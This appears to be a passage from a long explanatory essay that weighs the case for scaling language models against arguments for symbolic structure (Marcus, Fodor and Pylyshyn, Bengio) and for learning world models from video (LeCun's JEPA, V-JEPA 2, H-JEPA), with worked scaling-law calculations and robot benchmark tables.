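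Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss in transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell as a smooth power law with both model size and computation. Doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5%, and using ten times as much computation, optimally allocated, cut it by about 11%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. The network's shape mattered much less. A transformer with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

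They also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other web text that differed from the training data. The loss on these sources was higher than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together. This is encouraging evidence for generality, though all of these sources are ordinary writing and so differed only mildly from the training data.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use extra computation mainly to train larger models. With ten times the computation, the model should grow about 5.4-fold and the data only 1.9-fold. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the size of GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

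*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann's team concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the disagreement partly to the step size in gradient descent, which developers reduce over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had planned that reduction for a single run length, so shorter runs gave worse results than they could have.

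### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss, in nats per token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constant A sets how large it is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
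- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data, with B and β playing the same roles.

Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies them to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
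| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

DeepMind trained two language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters but nearly five times the training data, and it did better on most of the tests that DeepMind gave both models. The number of parameters alone therefore did not predict which model would do better.

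Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so the hypothetical model needs 100 times Chinchilla's computation. The loss falls from about 1.94 to 1.81, which roughly halves the part above the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from about 14% to about 16%. Supporters of scaling can cite the halving, and sceptics the rise of two percentage points, as measures of the same improvement.

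The constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), recovered the data from one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants fitted those data poorly, and that the margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit had E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

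With these values, the loss falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and the part above the floor shrinks by 56%. The new fit still supports the advice to increase parameters and data together. But its floor, about 1.82, is slightly higher than the loss of 1.81 that the original formula predicts for the larger model. The two fits therefore give fairly similar predictions for the next increase in scale but different estimates of how far the loss can eventually fall.

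Such formulas have also worked well as forecasts. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI used this fit shortly after GPT-4's training began to predict its final loss, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or how much computation it used, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

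### From predicting text to understanding it

A lower loss matters for general AI only if better prediction brings understanding. Gwern argues that it does by describing what a model learns as its error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. An untrained model starts at 8 bits, and learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5. Learning spelling and then associations between words brings it below 3. At about 2, the model's sentences start to make sense, and between 1 and 2, a few sentences at a time can pass for human writing. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7.

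Gwern argues that the remaining gap between a language model and a person in predicting text consists of everything the model still gets wrong. For example, it might predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or describe a character as alive and ten sentences later as dead. To correct these errors, the model has to represent what the text is about, such as freezers or who has died, and not only its grammar. He says a system that predicted every text as well as a person could do any job that consists of writing.

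GPT-3 provided the main early support. Its developers trained it only to predict the next token, but it could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt (the text that a user gives it) without any change to its weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, for instance, it would supply the fourth translation. It probably learned to do this because documents are full of lists, dialogues and exercises with their own patterns, and a model that works out a pattern early predicts the rest better. GPT-2 had shown much less of this ability.

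GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a few examples looked relevant to AGI because it is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, Brown and colleagues also checked whether it had memorised its arithmetic. They searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17. But GPT-3 did not retain what it learned from a prompt after the prompt was gone, so this was not the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues later looked for in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

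Gwern's own numbers show a weakness in the argument. He calculates that a model which always chose the right pronoun for Janelle would improve on one that guessed "he" or "she" at random by less than 0.02 bits per character, and he concludes that the last small improvements are the most valuable. But if important abilities barely affect the average, a fall in the average is poor evidence that a model has acquired them, since it could have learned thousands of names and stock phrases instead. Gwern considered this possibility, and also that there might not be enough of the necessary text, and said that the argument had never convinced him before GPT-3.

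His figures for GPT-3 also need correcting. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, and wondered what a further 30% fall would bring. The first number is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was closer to a quarter. A modest fall in loss accompanied a large gain in ability, which is consistent with his view that the last improvements matter most. But it also makes the gain from the next fall harder to predict.

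Comparing a model with people at prediction is also a poor measure of its reasoning. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse than even fairly small models at guessing the next token, though those models plainly could not reason as well as people. A model can therefore overtake people at prediction long before it matches them at reasoning, although perfect prediction might still require understanding.

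### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected cases where abilities did not improve smoothly with scale, even though the loss falls smoothly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

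Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. Steady gains per digit therefore look like a sudden leap in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the leap became a smooth rise. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both of which produce abrupt changes in score.

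Wei answered that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, not an answer that is nearly right. Finding a smooth measure afterwards is also easier than choosing one in advance that will predict a useful ability. Du and colleagues supported this side in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), where they found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous scoring.

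The case for scaling does not depend on whether abilities appear suddenly or grow smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not deny that larger models can do more, and smooth growth would make it easier for developers to plan for new abilities. For general AI, it matters more whether an ability extends beyond cases that resemble the training data. GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right and about 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit ones and a tenth of the five-digit ones. A person who has learned to carry can add numbers of any length, if slowly. Gwern blamed part of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic on how its developers split numbers into tokens, which a developer can change without abandoning scaling.

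## The case that networks also need symbols and built-in structure

Gwern and Sutton expected large networks to discover whatever structure they need. Their critics reply that a learner has to start with some structure, because many rules fit any finite set of examples and a blank learner may settle on the wrong one. This argument is older than deep learning and was originally about human learners.

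### Why nobody understands only one of a pair

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the argument in 1988, when neural networks were newly popular in psychology under the name connectionism. They observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that any native English speaker who can say "John loves the girl" can also say "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book lacks it, and may know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat".

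Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by arguing that people build sentences from parts. If a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, and "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, then anyone who knows the rule and the words can form both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts have parts too, and that the mind has a "language of thought". They were willing to bet that most animals' minds also work this way. An animal that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

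Some connectionists proposed representing a thought as a set of active features, but such a set doesn't show which features belong together. The features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient can stand for John loving Mary. If Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient are added, the set can mean either that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally or that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. More specific features, such as one for John as the agent of loving Mary, remove the ambiguity. But 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million such features (1,000 × 100 × 1,000), while a system that combines parts needs only 1,100 symbols and a rule for combining them.

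Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a program that manipulates symbols, but they thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware. According to *Systematicity redux*, this leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought, connectionism is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. Researchers offered quite a number of networks as a way out, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them escaped the dilemma.

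Only half of this dilemma is a problem for someone building AI, because a network that implements symbols still works. The practical question is whether training makes a network systematic. A transformer differs from the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised because it keeps a separate vector for each word instead of one set of features for the whole sentence. But nothing in its design guarantees that it will handle "the girl loves John" as well as it handles "John loves the girl". It might learn to do so from billions of sentences, or it might handle common combinations and fail on rare ones. Later researchers have tested this directly.

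### The network that returned 14 for 15

In 1997, Gary Marcus showed that a network can learn its training examples without learning the rule behind them. He trained three-layer networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, with one input unit and one output unit per digit, using only even numbers as training examples (*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, Marcus, 2018). The table shows the results for a four-digit version in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020).

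| Input | In the training data? | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 0010, 0100, 1000, 1010 | Yes | Correct |
| 0110, 1100, 1110 | No, but even | Correct |
| 0011 (3) | No, and odd | 0010 (2) |
| 1001 (9) | No, and odd | 1000 (8) |
| 1111 (15) | No, and odd | 1110 (14) |

Gradient descent explains the errors. It changes each weight in proportion to the value that the weight multiplies. The last input digit was 0 in every training example, so training never changed the weights leading out of it. The correct last output digit was also always 0, so training pushed that output towards 0 whatever the rest of the input was. Given 15, which is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, the network copies the 8, the 4 and the 2, omits the 1 and returns 14. Marcus found that adding hidden units or layers didn't help, and neither would make those weights change.

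He describes the training examples as a cloud of points and calls the region around them the training space. His networks could interpolate, giving correct answers for new cases inside that region, such as 6 and 14, but they could not extrapolate to cases outside it. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning still had no general solution to this problem, and that this was his main reason for looking elsewhere for AGI.

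The experiment is good evidence that some built-in structure helps, but weaker evidence that the structure must consist of symbols. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits and write 0" fit the training data equally well, and people choose the first because they assume that all the positions work alike. A programmer can build in this assumption by defining f(x) = x with a variable x, and a network designer can do so by making every position share the same weights, as in a convolutional network. Marcus acknowledges that convolution solves a class of problems like this one, though he doesn't consider it a general solution.

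A supporter of scaling could also add odd numbers to the training data. The disagreement is then about whether a dataset the size of the internet still leaves out anything comparable to the odd numbers. Marcus thinks it always will, because language and everyday life keep producing new cases. He accepts that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique.

People seem to need far fewer examples. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in a pattern such as "la ta ta" for two minutes. The infants then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. They had already heard months of speech, so they weren't learning from scratch, but Marcus cites later work suggesting that newborns can do something similar.

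### Ten concerns about deep learning

By 2018 deep learning had transformed image and speech recognition. Marcus listed ten concerns about deep learning and traced many of them to the difficulty of generalising beyond the space of training examples.

Marcus introduces his concerns about data and transfer with a made-up word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who reads this definition can say at once whether they have one. Deep networks had no way to learn from a definition, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions of examples. Marcus cites Brenden Lake and colleagues, whose papers include *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, to support his claim that people learn complex rules much more efficiently.

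What the networks learned was also fragile. According to a popular video, DeepMind's Atari system had realised it could win Breakout by digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks. A more advanced DeepMind system failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. Vicarious's alternative design coped with several such changes, although it apparently couldn't play as wide a range of games.

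Robin Jia and Percy Liang found similar fragility in systems that answer questions about a passage by picking out words from it. One passage said that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, mean accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. The drop shows that the 75% had overstated how well the systems understood what they read, although 36% is not an estimate of everyday accuracy, since the added sentences were designed to mislead.

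Marcus objected that most networks treated a sentence as a flat sequence of words, whereas linguists describe it as phrases inside other phrases. A system that can't represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out who is leaving whom. These networks did best when the text stated the answer explicitly, and much worse when they had to combine several sentences or use background knowledge.

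Marcus was also concerned about causation and prior knowledge. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing up causes both. Researchers had trained one network to predict whether towers of blocks would fall without giving it any of Newton's laws, and he thought this was typical of a field that preferred to leave known facts out. He doubted that deep learning had much to offer on commonsense questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and as far as he knew, nobody had tried using it to answer them.

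Marcus's remaining concerns were about trust and engineering. Developers could not tell what a network had learned by reading its millions of parameters. Image classifiers had mistaken 3D-printed turtles for rifles and lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs. Marcus also doubted that deep learning would work well where the world keeps changing, and expected it to fail as Google Flu Trends had. That system had predicted flu from web searches, then missed the peak of the 2013 season. The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou had contrasted his field with aircraft design, where engineers can guarantee how each part will perform before combining them.

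Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but as "one tool among many". He saw some value in unsupervised learning, though he expected less from it than LeCun and Hinton did. He wrote that networks trained without labels still need a lot of data and still have no explicit variables. He was more interested in how children set themselves problems, as his daughter did when she worked out how to climb through the gap in the back of a chair.

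### The four steps of 2020

Two years later Marcus described what he would add. His goal was robust AI, which can apply what it knows across many problems as reliably as an ordinary adult. His four steps were:

- a hybrid architecture, which combines learning from large datasets with operations over variables;
- a large store of abstract and often causal knowledge, mostly learned, but starting from built-in frameworks for time, space and causality;
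- methods of reasoning over that knowledge;
- cognitive models, i.e. up-to-date internal records of who and what is present in a situation and how things stand.

One of his tests of GPT-2 shows the purpose of the last step. Given the text "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join", GPT-2 wrote that there were now seventeen frogs. It had correctly predicted that a number should come next, but not which number. A system with a cognitive model would record six frogs, update the record to four and then seven, and give seven as the answer.

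Built-in knowledge would help with objects the system has never seen. Marcus and two colleagues had written general principles about containers, such as that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. A robot might use principles like these to work out that water can leave an unfamiliar kettle only through the spout when the lid is on. When GPT-2 was given a sentence about this to complete, its completion described the water coming out of "the top half of the kettle".

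Marcus acknowledged a serious gap in the proposal. Operations over variables don't explain how a system learns, and he knew of no system that could learn principles like the ones about containers. The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand, the CYC project, began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years. CYC could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after its staff had translated the story into formal logic. Most researchers who knew of CYC considered it a failure.

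He had better evidence that hybrids can work on narrower problems. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves, and it played worse with the networks alone. Google Search used neural networks alongside a symbolic database of facts.

Three months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Marcus also argued that more text would probably not be enough. Google had just trained a chatbot called Meena on 341 gigabytes of text, nearly ten times as much as GPT-2, yet in one conversation it named Avenged Sevenfold as both its favourite and its least favourite band. Marcus compared waiting for cognitive models to emerge from larger datasets to "waiting for a miracle". He gives no measurements of how often Meena and GPT-2 contradicted themselves, so his comparison of the two is too crude to settle the matter.

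### Bengio's reply

Marcus and Bengio debated these questions on 23 December 2019 at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020) quotes Marcus as saying a year later that the issue had been whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach AGI.

Accounts of the debate differ on how much Bengio and Marcus disagreed. AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) found common ground on hybrid systems and differences over terminology and history, and *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* reports that both saw a need for the two sides to collaborate. But Marcus later wrote in the magazine Noema that Bengio had explicitly denied the need for symbol manipulation. Some of the disagreement was clearly about words. Montreal.AI's *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists five written replies that the two exchanged by New Year's Day, including Bengio's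 definition of deep learning.

Bengio stated his position most clearly in the written exchange, which Marcus quotes. He bet that variants of deep learning could achieve the "symbolic-like computation" that people perform, but very differently from classical symbolic programs. He expected such systems to have human limitations, such as handling only a few levels of nesting, but also to learn, cope with uncertainty and avoid the enormous searches that had slowed symbolic reasoning. He, LeCun and Hinton took a similar position in their 2021 lecture.

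Marcus answered that a network's behaviour alone can't show which of them is right, because a network could manipulate symbols without its designers realising it. Researchers would have to check whether its internal components correspond to variables, the values assigned to them and operations on them. If they did, he would count this as a victory for both symbols and networks, and if none did, as a defeat for symbols.

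This is a reasonable test of what intelligence requires, but not of the case for scaling. If a very large network trained only to predict text turned out to contain something that works like variables, Marcus would be right that robust intelligence needs them, and Gwern would be right that scaling can produce them.

The disagreement about built-in knowledge bears more directly on scaling. In the debate, Bengio accepted convolution as a built-in assumption because it takes only "three lines of code", but he was wary of requiring designers to specify much more than a few bits of information. Marcus replied that the brain starts with a lot of structure, and that genes can specify it compactly because they work as building instructions rather than a complete plan. This shows that innate knowledge is possible, but not which knowledge an AI system needs. Evolution also had to discover that knowledge,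 and a supporter of scaling could say that pre-training now does the same job.

Danny Lange, an AI executive at the software company Unity, gave a different defense of deep learning in a discussion published by MIT Technology Review in March 2020. He argued that a network with enough data and the right architecture can learn abstractions that people can't interpret but that work for many tasks. Because he specified the right architecture as well as enough data, his argument leaves room for some built-in structure.

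Hinton was the most hostile to hybrids, comparing work on them to using petrol engines in the age of electric cars. Marcus complained that Hinton had not explained his objection at any length in recent years, and responded to objections he had heard from others. Some said that the brain has no symbols, and Marcus replied that people can learn formal logic and write computer programs. He added that AI could use symbols even if brains didn't, just as computers use arithmetic chips that brains lack.

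### Which concerns have lasted

Marcus's claim that nobody had tried commonsense questions with deep learning was out of date within two years. His own 2020 paper quotes GPT-2's answers to many such questions. By then he was objecting that the answers were unreliable. Current chatbots easily answer his question about the polyester shirt. They can also use "schmister" correctly after reading its definition in a prompt, which deals with his objection that networks can't learn from definitions.

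Marcus's concern about the amount of data still applies, though in a different form. Users no longer have to supply thousands of examples for each new task, but a person hears or reads only a tiny fraction of GPT-3's pre-training text in a lifetime, so the comparison with human learners still supports him.

Reading and inference have improved a great deal. GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing, which would have been hard to imagine when Jia and Liang misled earlier systems with one sentence. Transfer has improved too. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI are far beyond what could be expected of a system that failed when someone moved the paddle.

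The clearest remaining weakness is long-term memory, for which GPT-5 scored zero. Current models can refer back to much longer conversations than Meena could, but that record disappears when the conversation ends, so they still lack the lasting records of particular people and things that Marcus had asked for.

The engineering concerns have also lasted, partly because better test scores can't resolve them. A score measures how often a model was right on the test cases, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee Bottou described, which would let an engineer know in advance how the model will behave in a larger system.

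### Do tools vindicate the hybrid view?

Many language models can now call other programs. For an arithmetic problem, the model writes a short program, an interpreter runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. A model that writes a program for Marcus's copying task can define f(x) = x, and the interpreter will return 15 for 15 whether or not the training data contained odd numbers.

This is a hybrid by the standard Marcus used in 2020. He counted OpenAI's robot hand for solving Rubik's cube as one because a conventional algorithm worked out the moves, though its developers never called it a hybrid. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus describes hybrids as a middle way between neural networks and symbol manipulation. He could point out that developers have added the kind of component he said was missing.

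Another essay in Noema presents his proposal as adding a hard-coded symbolic module to a pattern-completing network. It also claims that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs to manipulate symbols. If so, the disagreement is about where that ability comes from. Engineers wrote the interpreter, but the model learned from data how to choose the variables and write the program, which is much closer to Bengio's bet. A person who uses a calculator for long division also relies on a symbolic machine, but few people would call the calculator a missing part of the person's mind.

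The success of tools therefore supports Marcus's claim that exact operations over variables make a network more reliable. Comparing models of different sizes with and without an interpreter would show whether scaling reduces the need for one. If the interpreter's advantage shrank steadily as models grew, it would be mainly a convenience, but if the advantage stayed the same, scaling alone would not be replacing it. Tools support the rest of his plan much less, because a model can learn to call an interpreter without any built-in framework for time, space or causality.

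## The case for learning from video and action instead of text

Marcus thinks learned representations need symbols alongside them. LeCun and Sutton are content to let networks learn their own representations, but think predicting human text is the wrong way to learn them. LeCun wants networks to learn mainly by watching the world, whereas Sutton wants them to act in it and learn from what happens.

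LeCun accepts that language models are useful for writing code and finding information. According to the notes to his talk *World Models* (2026), he doesn't think they lead to human-level intelligence, because they can't predict the consequences of their actions.

### What a child sees

In a 2025 seminar at New York University, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun compared a language model's training data with what a child sees. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry one byte a second, the child has received 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the model. Yet nobody could read the model's text in a lifetime. At 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day it would take about 300,000 years. (LeCun's slide gives 450,000, which fits an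 eight-hour day.)

Counting bytes is a crude way to compare visual input with text, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, while text contains what somebody thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence, although touch and hearing teach them about the physical world too. LeCun gave better evidence when he pointed out that AI systems could prove theorems and pass the bar exam, but no robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any 10-year-old can do without practice.

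### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun set out his alternative in a position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), which asks how machines could learn to represent the world, predict and act largely by observation. According to the JEPA Wiki's summary of the paper (*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*), trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous, so a machine should learn as much as it can by watching.

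In LeCun's design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model predicts which states would follow from an imagined series of actions, a cost module scores the outcome, and an actor module searches for the series with the lowest cost. The system plans at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the top-level plan might be to go to the airport and catch a plane. A lower-level plan then gives the steps for reaching the airport, starting with going down to the street and hailing a taxi.

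The world model could in principle predict video frames, but LeCun (2022) argues that a network trained to make a single prediction will average all the plausible futures. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), a network that predicts either value has an average squared error of 0.5, while one that predicts grey (0.5) has an error of 0.25. Training therefore favours grey, and the same averaging across the whole frame produces a blurred image.

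His remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It takes two parts of a scene, x and y, such as the present and the next moment of a video, and works in three steps:

- An encoder turns each part into a representation, s_x and s_y.
- A predictor estimates s_y from s_x and, if an agent is acting, from its action a.
- Training reduces the distance between the predictor's estimate and s_y, and never compares pixels.

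The encoder can leave out unpredictable or irrelevant details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. LeCun compares this with physics, where researchers describe a system with a few variables that make prediction possible and ignore the rest.

LeCun's argument about blur is sound for networks that make one prediction, but it doesn't rule out all video generation. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, can pick one plausible future and draw it sharply. His other objection still applies, because such a model has to use capacity to draw every leaf. A JEPA can also average possible futures if it makes only one prediction. If a ball may roll left or right and the difference matters, it will predict something in between. LeCun's design includes an extra variable that selects among the possible futures, but not every JEPA has one.

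### How training avoids collapse

JEPA training can reach zero error without learning anything useful, a failure researchers call collapse. If the encoder gives every input the same code, say (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0) and be correct. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because its targets are real frames, which differ from one another.

One way to prevent collapse is to add mismatched pairs and train the network to give the two items in each different codes, as in the work on image crops that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton described in 2021. LeCun says that this scales very badly as codes get longer. Another way is to produce the target s_y with a second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. Gradient descent changes only the first encoder and the predictor, so it can't directly make all the targets alike. LeCun admits that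 researchers don't fully understand why this works. Mo and Tong found that the moving average did not reliably prevent complete collapse in the image version of JEPA, and added another term to the training error.

That term, from a method called VICReg, penalises the network if any number in the code hardly varies between inputs, or if two of the numbers carry the same information. A constant code has no variance, so it gets a large penalty. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a similar method, SIGReg, which discourages the encoder from collapsing to a single point by pushing the codes for many inputs towards a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

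French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* describes JEPAs as "notoriously fragile" to build, but SIGReg has made training simpler. According to French Tech Journal, LeWorldModel, a small JEPA by LeCun, Lucas Maes and others, has about 15 million parameters and trains stably from raw pixels with only two error terms.

### V-JEPA 2 and its robot tests

The largest early test of these ideas came from Meta, where LeCun then worked. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The network received videos with patches missing and predicted the representations of those patches.

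The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. To plan, the system takes a picture of the goal and predicts the results of 800 possible actions. It keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal's representation, samples new actions near those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out one action, and the system plans again from a new camera image.

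Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
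| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from about 20 attempts, so gaps of 10 or 15 points may be due to chance, but most are much larger. In one laboratory, the team also tried Cosmos, a model that generates video. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task and needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds. This supports LeCun's view that generating every detail is wasteful, though this was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos.

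V-JEPA 2 also had help that a 10-year-old at a dinner table doesn't need. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it two intermediate pictures, one of which showed the object already in the gripper. This may be why it did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

LeCun objects to scaling text prediction, not to scaling in general, and the project also benefited from scale. Using 22 million videos instead of 2 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and enlarging the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added another 1.5 points.

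### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, a Paris company that began work in January 2026. The company's *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) repeats his argument that generative models work for language but not for sensor data, much of which is unpredictable.

In October 2026, five researchers with AMI affiliations, including LeCun, published *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a hierarchical version of JEPA. It stacks several world models, each with its own representation. Each level takes steps twice as long as those at the level below, so one step at the third level covers four at the first. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level beneath.

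In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels took less computation. Probes, small classifiers trained to read facts out of a representation, showed that the higher levels kept the robot's location but lost the position of its legs. A leg's position is hard to predict several steps ahead, so the higher levels learned to drop it without any instruction about which information mattered.

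However, the levels discarded little on data about handling objects, where everything moves at similar speeds. With three levels, performance on a block-pushing task was poor, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. All the success rates come from simulators, and Zhang and colleagues tested their plans for real robots only against recorded video.

French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) counts another October paper, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), as AMI's work, but the paper's authors list Meta and academic institutions as their affiliations. They trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of robot video. A formula fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the larger ones. On a real robot, the largest model grasped objects in 67% of attempts and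 completed pick-and-place tasks in 27%, this time given only a picture of the final state. However, the formula also suggests that the prediction error is already close to the lowest achievable with the current data and computing budget.

LeCun has also worked on improving language models. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero) adds a JEPA-style term to a language model's training so that the model learns more from the same text. JEPA-style training and text prediction can therefore be combined, whatever LeCun thinks of the latter as a route to human-level AI.

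### Do errors compound?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is that their errors accumulate over long answers. A model writes one token, adds it to its input and writes the next. If each token independently has a probability e of making the answer incorrect, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a major redesign.

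The calculation is correct if errors are independent, an assumption noted on his slide. But errors often cluster, because a model may be accurate on one problem and very inaccurate on another. Suppose the error rate per token is 0.1% on nine problems out of ten and 9.1% on the tenth. The average is still 1%, but the model gets about 81% of 100-token answers right instead of 37%.

The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from an error. A model solving a mathematics problem may write that its approach is wrong and start again, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 10% chance per step of detecting the error and recovering. In the long run it is on the right track about 91% of the time (0.10/(0.10 + 0.01)), so long answers don't have to fail.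 But the model has to detect its mistakes, and some can't be undone. For example, it may not be able to restore a file it has deleted.

Lower error rates help even if LeCun's assumptions hold. If the error rate per token, e, falls from 1% to 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds about as often as one of 100 tokens did before. Language models now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023, and lower error rates and better recovery from errors could both have contributed.

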